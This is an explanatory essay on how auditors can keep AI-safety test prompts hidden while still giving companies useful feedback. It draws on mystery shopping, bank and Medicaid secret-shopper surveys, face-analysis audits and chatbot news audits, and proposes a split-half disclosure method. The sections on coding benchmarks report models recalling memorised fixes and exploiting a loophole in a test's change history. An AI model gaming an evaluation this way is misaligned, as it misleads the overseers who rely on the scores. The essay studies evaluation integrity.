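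Congress also created a legal privilege in 1996 for lenders that test themselves for discrimination, and HUD explained in the Federal Register (1997) how it would apply the law. A lender can keep the results from people who sue it, but only if it takes appropriate steps to correct any likely violations it finds. An AI auditor could similarly keep a company's failures out of the public report for a few months if the company uses that time to repair them.

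### A rater that never goes to court

The American cases usually support secrecy before and during a test, and disclosure under restrictions once the tester accuses somebody. The details vary with the court and the kind of evidence.

| Stage | What testers can usually keep secret | What they usually have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| During the test | Everything | Nothing |
| Complaint to HUD, under the 2003 memo | Names and methods, from the landlord | All related tests, to HUD |
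| Lawsuit before trial | Names and methods, from the public; lawyers' unused prompts, from the other side | Recordings of the accused, and the tests they rely on |
| Trial | Very little of what they rely on | The evidence itself, often in open court |

These are mostly rules for lawsuits in the United States, and they don't require a charity that only publishes a grade to show anyone its prompts. That could change if the charity became an expert witness or a party in a lawsuit, for example because a company sued it for defamation. If it defended its grade in court by citing its test results, it would probably have to let the company examine how it got them.

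A rater could also follow the courts' example, since a bad grade may cost a company more than a lawsuit would. For instance, it could show disputed prompts to the company's outside lawyer and an independent expert, and publish the total number of prompts it sent. But a judge can punish people who break a protective order. A rater would have to rely on a contract, or on a threat like MLCommons' permanent ban, and it might never find out if someone broke the agreement.

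## What do mystery-shopping programmes reveal, and when?

Mystery shoppers pose as customers and report how a business treated them. The terms of disclosure are often settled before the first visit, whereas courts decide what testers must disclose once a dispute has started. Many businesses hire shoppers to test their own staff, and they want accurate results as well as better service. Regulators and competitors also send shoppers, but they can't count on the business to cooperate.

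### Businesses that test their own staff

MRS (2011), the British association for market researchers, tells its members to make sure that a client has told its staff that shoppers may visit, what it hopes to learn, how it will use the results, and whether the results could affect their terms of employment. The employer should also describe the kinds of things shoppers will check, but it doesn't have to say exactly when they will come, exactly what they will cover or what sort of people they will be. MRS treats this general warning as informed consent, and would prefer employers to use the results for training and rewards rather than discipline.

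Some employers give staff more notice at first and less later. *Secrets to successful mystery shopping* describes a programme at university libraries that gave staff the start and end dates of the first round. The staff didn't know which visitors were shoppers, but the dates made them more comfortable with the idea. Later the libraries stopped giving dates and told staff only that shopping would happen regularly. The libraries also had to write down what good service meant, because they had no written standards for their reference and circulation desks.

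Staff who help design a mystery-shopping programme are more likely to accept the shoppers. *Mystery shopping programmes and human resource management* (1998) recommends involving staff at every stage so that they don't regard shoppers as spies.

A company that sends mystery shoppers to a competitor can't warn the competitor's employees, so MRS forbids it to record or identify those employees and lets it report only combined results. The same limits apply to a regulator that hasn't made sure the employees were warned. These rules protect people who might lose a bonus or a job over one bad conversation. A chatbot doesn't need that protection, so an AI auditor can publish individual responses without exposing anyone in the same way.

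### Calls to doctors' offices

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many states run it through private insurers, which publish directories of the doctors who accept their patients. These directories can be badly wrong. Maryland's secret shoppers could verify insurance coverage for only 46% of the listed providers, according to Families USA's *Federal Budget Reconciliation Law and Other Recent Medicaid Rule-Making Implementation Timeline*.

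Under a 2024 federal rule, states will have to hire an independent organisation to run secret-shopper surveys of each insurer every year. eCFR's *Network adequacy standards*, the official online text, requires the shoppers to check whether listed doctors belong to the insurer's network, whether their addresses and phone numbers are right, and whether they accept new patients. Shoppers must also find out how soon they can get an appointment. The wait can be at most 10 business days for outpatient mental health care and 15 for primary care, though states can set stricter limits. An insurer complies if appointments are available within the limit at least 90% of the time.

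The shoppers have three business days to report a directory error to the state, which has another three to pass it on to the insurer. The report must contain enough detail for the insurer to correct the entry. The deadline doesn't apply to late appointments, which are harder to fix than a wrong phone number. The state later posts the overall results on its website.

Telling an insurer which directory entries are wrong does little harm to the next survey, because each survey draws a new random sample. Suppose a directory lists 10,000 doctors and half the entries are wrong. Shoppers check 400 entries, find 200 errors and report them all. If the insurer corrects only those 200, the directory's accuracy rises from 50% to 52%, and a new random sample the next year will still show an error rate of about 48%. An AI auditor can't disclose failures as freely, because writing new prompts costs more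 than drawing new names from a directory.

The rule is weaker on who may do the testing and how. The organisation counts as independent if it isn't part of the state's Medicaid agency, isn't one of these insurers, and has no ownership or control ties to the insurers it surveys. A firm that earns most of its money consulting for those insurers could still qualify. Machledt and Yiu (2025), in a guide to the surveys, note that the rule includes only a few methodological standards.

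The surveys don't become compulsory until the first contract period that starts on or after July 9, 2028, a date that was still in the rule in June 2026. Many states already run them voluntarily.

Insurers that sell plans on the federal health insurance marketplace now have similar duties, but they hire the shoppers themselves. *Appointment Wait Time Guidance*, from CMS, the federal agency that also oversees Medicaid, set the same limits for mental health and primary care from 2025, with the same 90% pass mark. One insurer, Priority Health, told doctors' offices in advance, in *CMS secret shopper survey assessing appointment wait times launches soon*, that the survey would run from January to mid-May, that the company Press Ganey would make the calls, and that callers would pose as new patients. The offices didn't know which of them Press Ganey would choose or which calls would be tests.

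Priority Health advised offices to tell their staff about the survey and make sure the office's contact details were up to date. Correct contact details help every patient, but an office could also keep a few early appointments free for new patients until mid-May and then stop.

### Visits to British banks

In 2012 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, sent shoppers to six large firms to ask for investment advice. The FSA's *Assessing the quality of investment advice in the retail banking sector* (2013) explains that a research company recruited volunteers with £30,000 to £40,000 to invest and had them record their meetings. The volunteers had no script and answered questions about their own finances truthfully. They didn't know that the FSA was behind the project.

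The FSA assessed 231 visits. The advice was unsuitable in 11% of them, and in another 15% the adviser hadn't learned enough about the customer to tell whether it was suitable. The FSA had published guidance on assessing customers' appetite for risk in March 2011, a year before the visits began, so the firms knew roughly what standard they had to meet.

The recordings also exposed faults that the banks' own checks might have missed. One customer said she wanted to invest for three years and then spend the money on a holiday, but the adviser's written report gave her term as at least five years. Another adviser entered a 20-year term to get around a limit in the bank's software. Anyone who reviewed only the files would have thought the advice matched the customer's wishes. An AI auditor might learn more from its own conversations with a chatbot than from a company's summary of its behaviour.

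The result depended heavily on what the shoppers asked for. Nine in ten asked to invest for at least five years, and the rest for three or four. Most of the roughly 23 visits in the second group ended in unsuitable advice, and these made up about half or more of the roughly 25 unsuitable cases overall. If the FSA had split the visits evenly between the two requests, and advisers had behaved the same way, at least 29% of visits would have ended in unsuitable advice instead of 11%.

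The FSA used few short-term requests because a good adviser would probably not recommend an investment, leaving the FSA nothing to assess. The short-term visits it did assess may therefore have made advisers look worse than they were. Readers can work this out only because the FSA published its mix of requests.

The firms heard about the problems well before the public did. The visits ended in September 2012, and the FSA raised its concerns with Santander later that year. Santander immediately stopped giving investment advice in its branches, according to *Santander UK fined £12.4m for widespread investment advice failings* by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which replaced the FSA in 2013. The FSA published its findings in February 2013 without naming the six firms. The Financial Services Consumer Panel's *More transparency needed to break the cycle of bank misselling says Panel* (2013)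 called for the FSA to name them, since earlier reviews had found similar problems and misselling had continued. The FCA fined Santander in March 2014.

The delay gave the firms time to retrain advisers and look for past customers who deserved compensation. But customers choosing a bank in early 2013 couldn't tell which firms had given the most bad advice, although the FSA had found large differences between them.

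The FCA still uses mystery shoppers. Its *SUP 2.4 'Mystery shopping'* tells firms that the FCA records the shoppers' calls and meetings, and that it may share the results with the firms and may also use them to punish the firms. When the FCA looks at one practice across many firms, it may tell them the topic beforehand.

### Tests for lending discrimination

American regulators gave less notice in a case against BancorpSouth, a regional bank in Mississippi. In June 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department accused it of denying loans to some Black applicants more often than to similar white applicants and charging some Black borrowers more. The evidence included mystery shoppers and secret recordings, according to Makar. The case was the first in which the bureau used testers to support a discrimination claim, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB’s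 First Use of ‘Mystery Shopping’ Results in $10.6M Fine* (2016).

The alleged misconduct ran from at least 2011 to 2013, so the public learned of it about three years after that period ended. A regulator building a case has a reason to stay quiet, since a bank that knows about the tests could change its behaviour before the regulator has enough evidence. Meanwhile, the bank's customers keep dealing with a lender that may be discriminating against them.

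All of these programmes tested businesses against published standards and hid the individual visits or calls. They differed more in how soon the business got feedback it could use.

| Programme | What the business knows beforehand | What stays secret during the test | When the business gets specific feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house shopping under MRS's rules | Shoppers may come, and what kinds of things they will check | Exact dates, details and types of shopper | Whenever the employer chooses |
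| Medicaid surveys | The standards, and that a survey happens every year | Which calls are tests | Within six business days, for directory errors |
| British bank visits | Conduct rules and guidance | Which customers are shoppers | Within months of the last visit, in Santander's case |
| BancorpSouth | The law | Which applicants are testers | By the settlement in June 2016 |

### The survey that doctors stopped

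In 2011 the US health department planned to have callers pose as patients and ask 4,185 primary care doctors in nine states for an appointment. Each office would get at least two calls, one from someone claiming to have private insurance and one from someone claiming to have public insurance. The department wanted to know how hard it was to find a doctor, and whether doctors turned away the publicly insured. Doctors and some politicians accused the government of spying. The department dropped the plan in late June, within days of a New York Times report about it.

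The doctors had a stronger complaint than the British banks. Private doctors in America are mostly free to refuse patients with public insurance, so a doctor who turned a caller away might not have broken any rule. The department was measuring a shortage, but the doctors saw an attempt to catch them out. The Medicaid surveys avoid much of this problem because the insurers have signed contracts to provide care, the standards are public, and the insurers, not the doctors, have to comply.

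AI companies could make a similar complaint about a rater that hides its standards as well as its prompts.

### How far can a shopper be trusted?

Shoppers often can't take notes in front of staff and may have to remember what happened until they are out of sight, so MRS recommends short, simple visits. It also wants most of their questions to be about facts rather than feelings. Shoppers must also be believable, because one who sounds over-rehearsed may give the test away.

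Even a small error rate can distort a score. Suppose a branch serves 90% of its customers properly, and shoppers report each visit correctly 95% of the time. They will record a pass in 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of visits. If two such shoppers watched the same visit and erred independently, they would disagree nearly one time in ten.

Some shoppers are also stricter than others. To limit this bias, the FSA allowed each volunteer only one visit per firm and two in total. Its own staff judged the recordings, so the results didn't depend on the volunteers' memories.

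A business could also catch some mistakes by comparing shoppers' reports with complaints or customer surveys. Few did so in Britain in the 1990s, according to *The role of mystery shopping in the measurement of service performance* (1998), which drew on the views of research agencies and the managers who hired them.

An AI auditor has transcripts, but it still needs to check how often two graders agree on the same response and whether one grader is unusually strict.

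### A rating based on ten visits

When a tester makes only a few visits, chance affects the results more than memory does. A branch that passes eight visits out of ten scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%, which covers both awful and excellent branches.

A pass mark doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a regulator has callers phone a clinic and passes it if at least 90% of them get an appointment in time. This table shows how likely the clinic is to pass, assuming the calls are independent.

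| Share of all patients who get a timely appointment | Chance of passing with 10 calls | Chance of passing with 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 74% | 58% |
| 85% | 54% | 10% |
| 80% | 38% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 15% | Almost zero |

With ten calls and a 90% standard, a clinic at 80% still passes more than a third of the time, and one at exactly 90% fails about a quarter of the time. A hundred calls would catch nearly all the clinics at 80%, but wouldn't help much with one at exactly 90%.

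The British bank visits had the same weakness. If the FSA divided its 231 visits evenly among the six firms, each got about 38. For a firm with the average rate of poor advice, 26%, the margin of error would have been about 14 percentage points either way. The FSA could identify firms that were far worse than the others, but it couldn't have ranked all six reliably.

AI auditors can run many more tests, but they have the same problem when they divide their results too finely. A rater that spreads 1,000 prompts over 100 topics has only ten per topic, so its list of a chatbot's worst topics is mostly due to chance, even if its overall score is precise.

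### Announced and unannounced inspections

A Danish trial, *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers et al., 2017), tested whether surprise inspections find more faults. It randomly assigned 12 hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. Inspectors checked a shortened set of 113 accreditation indicators. Compliance was only 0.6 percentage points lower in the hospitals that had no warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

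Some hospital standards concern written procedures and equipment, which may be hard to change in the weeks before a visit. The hospitals also knew the standards. Advance warning probably matters more in a place like a leasing office, where staff can easily behave well for a day.

People change their behaviour once inspectors arrive, even without warning. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared older patients admitted during the week of a surprise inspection with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Within 30 days, 7.03% of the patients admitted during inspection weeks had died, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about 12 deaths per 10,000 admissions. In large teaching hospitals it was 0.38 points.

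The hospital's improvement disappeared after the inspectors left, so they saw slightly better care than patients usually got. Mystery shoppers largely avoid this problem because staff don't know they are being inspected. An AI auditor loses that advantage if it sends all its prompts in one recognisable burst, and might do better to spread them over several months.

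## Do companies fix what auditors show them?

A repaired chatbot may stay repaired, unlike a hospital, which can slip back once the inspectors leave. But the chatbot's maker has to find the fault first. If Cedar's maker learns only that its chatbot got a C on self-harm, it can't tell whether Cedar misses indirect hints, gives out the wrong helpline number or lectures people until they stop typing. An engineer could probably correct the number in an afternoon, but teaching Cedar to notice hints might take months.

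An auditor can help by describing the failures in more detail, though that also makes them easier to patch.

### Five levels of feedback

Cedar failed 220 of the auditor's 1,000 prompts. The auditor could tell its maker any of the following.

| Feedback | Example | What the maker can do with it | What the auditor gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 78% | Decide whether self-harm needs attention | Almost nothing |
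| Score by hazard | 70% on urgent prompts, 79% on the rest | Decide where to start | Roughly how the auditor divided the test |
| Failure pattern | Cedar often misses danger that a user mentions in passing while asking a practical question | Write similar messages and work on those | One kind of prompt, but not the wording |
| Sample of failures | 20 failed prompts with Cedar's responses | Reproduce the fault and look for its cause | 20 prompts |
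| Every failure | All 220 failed prompts with Cedar's responses | Dispute any mark and fix every case | 220 prompts, including the hardest |

Even an overall score reveals more about the test if the company can retake it whenever it likes. Cedar's maker could adjust only how Cedar responds to messages about medication, see whether the score changes, and gradually work out what the test contains. The auditor can prevent this by limiting retests or rounding the scores.

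Describing a failure pattern seems to be the most useful feedback, since engineers can write hundreds of their own examples from one good description. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a toolkit of this kind for developers alongside *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), their study of how four chatbots handled questions about the news. The toolkit sorts the errors into types, such as crediting a syndicated article to the wrong outlet or answering in an over-confident tone.

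But a pattern is partly the auditor's opinion about why a chatbot failed, and the auditor may be wrong. Perhaps Cedar seems to miss danger mentioned in passing only because those messages happen to be long. A few sample prompts, with the model version and settings, would let engineers check. For most ratings, a description of each common pattern and a handful of samples are probably enough. The company has a stronger claim to see every failure if it disputes the marks, or if the auditor is about to retire the prompts.

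### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known test of whether companies respond to an AI audit concerns face analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++, on portraits of members of parliament from African and European countries. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

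On December 19, 2017, the researchers sent the companies their paper with the company names removed. They published the results with the names 52 days later, on February 9, 2018. The paper gave the error rates for each group and described the photographs, but the companies didn't get the photographs themselves.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the original audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

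| Company | In the 2018 audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | All errors, May 2017 | All errors, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
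| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

IBM released a new version 66 days after the researchers sent the paper, and the other two audited companies took about six months. All three improved most on darker-skinned women, the group on which they had done worst. The improvements are too large to be chance, since each error rate for this group was measured on roughly 270 photographs and has a margin of error of at most about six percentage points.

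It is harder to be sure that the audit caused the improvements. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The researchers also didn't choose these two companies at random. They added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. But IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, which is fairly good evidence that it influenced them.

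Kairos evidently knew about the problem and still misclassified more than a fifth of the darker-skinned women. It may have needed the embarrassment of being named in the results, or it may have lacked the money, as it was much smaller than the other companies.

### Did the face-analysis companies patch or repair?

The follow-up reused the original photographs, so it can't fully show whether companies improved on other kinds of pictures. The researchers had not shared the set with any company, so companies could not simply have trained their software on it. But the paper explained how the researchers had built the set from public portraits, and IBM made its own version of the test. A company could have trained its software on similar portraits and improved at recognising politicians who face the camera in good light, without improving much on dim or blurry pictures.

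A second set of photographs, taken in different conditions, would have helped distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers acknowledged that the companies might have tuned their software too closely to this one test, and suggested testing the software on another balanced set.

How much a company appears to have fixed can also depend on how it scores its test. In its own test, IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while the follow-up found 17%. IBM had counted only the photographs on which its software was at least 99% confident. An AI company could similarly claim to have fixed a chatbot's medical advice by counting only the questions the chatbot agreed to answer.

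The repairs may also have been narrow in another way. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms and found that, when checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Publicity about one task evidently hadn't fixed the problem across the industry, though this doesn't prove that Microsoft's repair was shallow, because NIST tested a different task and mostly different products.

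### Chatbots that auditors tested again

The BBC published its first study of chatbots and the news in February 2025 and took part in the EBU's larger study a few months later. Comparing only the BBC's results from the two studies, the EBU and BBC found that the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The first round had 362 responses and the second had 237, so the margin of error on the 14-point drop is about eight points either way, if we treat the responses as independent.

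The companies couldn't have achieved this improvement just by fixing their chatbots' answers to the old questions, because the second round included new ones. One asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, which happened after the first round. But every chatbot's maker had heard about the first study, so there was no comparison group, and the improvement might have come from ordinary product development.

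The details don't suggest that the companies worked through the BBC's complaints one by one. The share of responses with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. Gemini's share fell from 46% to 25%, but 47% of its responses had significant sourcing problems, about the same as before. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o in both rounds and its accuracy didn't improve, so perhaps most of the other assistants' gains came from new models.

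The researchers also switched from paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity to free ones. If the free versions were worse, the comparison understates how much those products improved.

NewsGuard's repeated audits, by contrast, found that chatbots got worse. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% of the time a year later. NewsGuard named the chatbots for that anniversary, but it normally published only the combined results, so a company that read the usual monthly report could not tell how badly its own chatbot did.

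Vague feedback may not have caused the decline. As Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains, companies had meanwhile connected their chatbots to the web and made them respond to more prompts. EBU and BBC cite NewsGuard's figures showing that chatbots refused to answer 31% of the prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025. So in 2024 they repeated a false claim in 18 of every 69 answers, or 26%. At that rate, answering every prompt would have raised the share of prompts that drew a false claim from 18% to 26%. That accounts for nearly half of the increase, though the prompts they used to refuse may have been harder.

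By January 2026 the rate had fallen to a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), but this round covered 11 chatbots and a new set of ten false claims. A rater that changes its prompts every time needs a way to tell whether the new ones are easier. In August 2026 Huo reported that NPR and NewsGuard had searched for the same false stories on ordinary search engines, which failed more often than the chatbots did. Repeating both tests every year could help a rater, because a sudden improvement in both might suggest that the new stories were easier to debunk.

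### When Google removed its health summaries

Google offers a clearer example of a patch. The Guardian found that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, gave normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that they vary with age, sex, ethnicity and nationality. Someone with liver disease could have read such a summary and concluded that they were healthy.

After The Guardian presented its findings, Google removed the AI summaries for particular searches, including "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) notes that Google acted only on specific phrases, not on health searches in general. The Guardian then tried "lft reference range", using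 the abbreviation for liver function test, and still got a summary.

When TechCrunch tried the reworded queries hours later, they no longer produced AI summaries either, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026). But summaries still appeared for other examples that the Guardian had originally reported, according to *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws*.

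An auditor that retested only the original liver searches would have recorded a complete success and missed that the rewordings failed that morning and passed that afternoon. Google told reporters it doesn't comment on individual removals, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had blocked a few more phrases or dealt with a whole class of questions. To find out, the Guardian would have needed liver searches that it had never printed or mentioned to Google.

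Removing a bad summary protects readers, and for medical questions a company should probably do it quickly. But it doesn't fix the underlying system, and Google's was no better at explaining liver tests afterward.

### Private reports with a deadline

Computer-security researchers have a standard way to report flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in software tells its maker privately. The maker confirms the problem and writes a fix. The researcher publishes the details once the fix is out or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. Secrecy protects users from attackers in the meantime, and the deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the report.

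*Gender Shades* followed a similar procedure, giving the companies private notice, a publication date and a chance to respond. The Algorithmic Justice League, the campaign group that Buolamwini founded, later produced a report on applying the lessons of vulnerability disclosure to harmful algorithms.

Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed a broader system for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Testers would report flaws in a standard format. AI companies would run programmes to receive the reports, and would promise not to sue or ban testers who followed the rules. A shared centre would pass each report to other companies whose products might have the same flaw, since a prompt that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often works on others. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for testers who act in good faith.

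Disclosing the prompt would work well for a single dangerous flaw. If a prompt gets Cedar to give detailed instructions for suicide, the auditor should tell Cedar's maker that day, even if doing so makes next year's test less reliable.

Publishing the details after a fix suits a rating less well than a security hole. A security hole is usually a specific defect, and publishing the details does little harm once the maker has closed it. Cedar's 220 failures are only a sample, so similar faults may remain even after its maker fixes them all.

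Deadlines also make ratings harder to interpret. Suppose an auditor gives every company 90 days to respond before publishing its grades. If the auditor publishes the original grades, some will describe chatbots that have since changed. If it retests and publishes only the new grades, buyers will learn how well each company responds to a private warning, but not how its chatbot behaved before it. The auditor could publish both grades with their dates. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold, and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

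### Disclosing half of the failures

An auditor can show a company real examples of failures and still find out whether the company fixed the problem. The auditor needs to share a random half of the failures, keep the other half secret, and retest both.

Suppose the auditor randomly divides its 1,000 self-harm prompts into two sets of 500 before the test. Cedar fails 110 prompts in each. The auditor gives Cedar's maker the 110 failures from one set, with Cedar's responses, and says nothing about the other set. After the maker releases a new version, the auditor runs all 1,000 prompts again.

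Some failures will turn into passes even if nobody changes the chatbot, because its responses vary between runs. The auditor should therefore run the old version a second time before sharing anything. For example, if 11 of the 110 failures in each set pass on the second run and 11 of the 390 earlier passes fail, Cedar's score is still 78%.

| What Cedar's maker does | Disclosed failures that now pass | Hidden failures that now pass | Gap | Score on all 500 hidden-set prompts |
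|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 of 110 (10%) | 11 of 110 (10%) | 0 points | 78% |
| Patches the examples | 108 of 110 (98%) | 13 of 110 (12%) | 86 points | 78% |
| Repairs some faults and patches the rest | 105 of 110 (95%) | 61 of 110 (55%) | 40 points | 88% |
| Makes a general repair | 88 of 110 (80%) | 86 of 110 (78%) | 2 points | 93% |

Let *b* be the share of old failures that pass by luck, *d* the share of disclosed failures that now pass, and *h* the share of hidden failures that now pass. The repair accounts for *h* − *b*, and patching for *d* − *h*. In the third row, *d* is 95%, of which luck accounts for 10 percentage points, the repair for about 45 and patching for about 40.

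If the auditor had tested only the disclosed failures, the patch would have looked better than the general repair, scoring 98% to the repair's 80%. The auditor can instead publish the score on the hidden set as Cedar's new grade, so a company that knows this in advance gains nothing from a patch.

With 110 failures in each half, a gap of less than about 11 percentage points could easily be chance. The method works worse for better chatbots, because they have fewer failures to divide. A chatbot that failed only 20 prompts would have about ten in each half, so chance alone could produce a gap of 35 points. The auditor would have to write more hard prompts or combine several rounds.

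The auditor should also put all the versions of a scenario into the same set. If it wrote five versions of each scenario and scattered them across both sets, the maker could patch the version it had seen and accidentally fix the hidden ones, which would look like a real repair.

The company's logs are a bigger problem. Once Cedar's maker has 110 of the prompts, it can search its records for the account that sent them and read everything else that account sent. So the auditor should send the two sets from accounts the company can't link, and treat every prompt in the disclosed set as exposed, including those Cedar passed.

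It should also run some harmless prompts before and after the repair, in case Cedar passes both halves only because it now replies to every sad message with a helpline number.

The auditor would have fewer exposed prompts to replace each round if it disclosed less. With 300 prompts in the disclosed set and 700 in the hidden one, it would share about 66 failures and keep about 154. The margin of error on the gap would widen only from about 11 points to 12. Sixty-six examples may be too few for Cedar's maker to work out what is wrong. If so, Cedar will barely improve on the hidden prompts it failed, and the auditor can share more next time.

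## Can outsiders trust a rating whose prompts are hidden?

An auditor that shows a company half of its chatbot's failures helps that company, but a buyer or a journalist still sees only the grade. Suppose the self-harm auditor gives Cedar 78% and keeps every prompt secret. The auditor's answer key might be wrong in 50 places. Its graders might fail any response without an American phone number, which would be unfair to a chatbot whose users are mostly British. Alder's maker might have paid for the test and suggested some of the prompts. The published score would look the same in each case, and Cedar's maker couldn't prove anything was wrong.

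Hidden prompts make a rating harder to trust even when the auditor is honest, because honest auditors may not notice their own mistakes. Only people the auditor invites can look for faults in a hidden test, whereas anyone can check a public one. Readers then have to rely on the auditor's reputation, which may be based on earlier scores that outsiders couldn't check either.

### Three ways to check a rating

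Outsiders need the auditor's prompts to reproduce a score. They send the prompts to the same version of the chatbot, grade the responses by the same rules and check whether the score matches. This can expose a misreported result, but an error in the answer key will produce the same wrong score every time.

To replicate a finding, someone writes new prompts to the same design and checks whether the conclusion holds. This doesn't require the original prompts, and it can expose problems that rerunning them would miss. Truong and colleagues cite an informal test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming-contest site and none of ten recent ones. Rerunning only the older problems would have confirmed the perfect score.

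A reader can also ask whether the test measures what the auditor claims. If the self-harm prompts are all short messages, both a reproduction and a replication might confirm Cedar's 78%, even if Cedar does much worse in long conversations. The reader could see from a description of the test that it leaves out long conversations.

Hiding the prompts therefore prevents only public reproduction. But replication is not a complete substitute, because when two results differ, it often can't show which is right. If a second team writes its own prompts and Cedar's score drops to 70%, the original auditor may have been too generous, or the new prompts may be harder. Testing several chatbots helps distinguish the two. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all score eight points lower, the new prompts are probably harder, but if only Cedar does, its original score was probably too high.

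### Faults in a public coding test

In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real bugs in open-source software, and automated tests check each fix. OpenAI published its 500 problems in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

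In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests checked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for things the description left out. For instance, one description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.

These 82 problems make up 16% of the full set, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 84%, but Claude Mythos Preview scored 90% in CAISI's tests. If CAISI used the full set, that model must have passed some of the faulty problems, and it may have done so by guessing or remembering details that the descriptions omitted. OpenAI saw something like this in its own GPT-5.2, whose written reasoning on one problem mentioned an option from a later release of the software. The tests required that option, but the description didn't ask for it. GPT-5.2,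 Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all recite parts of some problems or their official fixes.

Keeping the test secret wouldn't have prevented all of this contamination, because the bugs and their fixes were already public. It also wouldn't have prevented the bad tests, which OpenAI found by reading the problems, the tests and the models' attempts. The owner of a hidden test can do the same.

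If the test had been hidden, outsiders could not have checked it themselves. Anyone can look up the examples OpenAI gave. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the problems itself and now labels the test "Flawed" on its page for *SWE-bench Verified*. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes another case, in which some models had found a loophole involving the software's change history. Outsiders could work out how much the loophole had affected the leaderboard because the test's operators had published logs of the models' attempts.

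Still, openness didn't lead to a quick and complete diagnosis. OpenAI took 18 months to publish this audit of a test it had helped create. It then recommended a different public test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that test's 731 public tasks are broken. Even reviewers who could read everything disagreed about the number. AI agents and a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, while experienced engineers counted 249. OpenAI's figures don't cover the tasks that SWE-Bench Pro's makers hold back.

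### Faults in a hidden mathematics test

FrontierMath shows that a test kept almost entirely secret can need many corrections. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 as a collection of original, very hard mathematics problems. The full set grew to 350 problems, of which 12 were public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the group corrected 135 problems in June 2026 and removed another 12, together 42% of the test.

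When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) says that in October 2025 the group knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%. But when Epoch AI used AI to check the problems, the review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to a May 2026 notice on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page.

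Earlier reviewers probably checked some faulty problems and missed the faults, since a random sample of 25 would have included ten or eleven faulty ones on average. Faults are easy to miss when a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. More readers might have caught more errors, but they would have needed expertise and patience.

The scores were a clue that some of the hidden problems might be flawed. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of the 290 hidden problems in the main set at least once, and repeated runs were adding fewer new solutions. Epoch AI guessed that current models would stall below 70%. It allowed 10% for errors and concluded that another 20% of the problems were probably too hard. Some of the unsolved problems were probably impossible to get right because the question or the answer was wrong. An auditor could number each hidden prompt and publish how often models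 pass it. Outsiders could then ask about prompts that every model fails, without reading them.

After the corrections, scores rose across the board but the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The original test was therefore still useful for choosing the best model for mathematics, but it badly understated how much mathematics AI could do. Errors like these would matter more in a safety rating with a fixed pass mark, since a chatbot could fail because of the auditor's mistakes.

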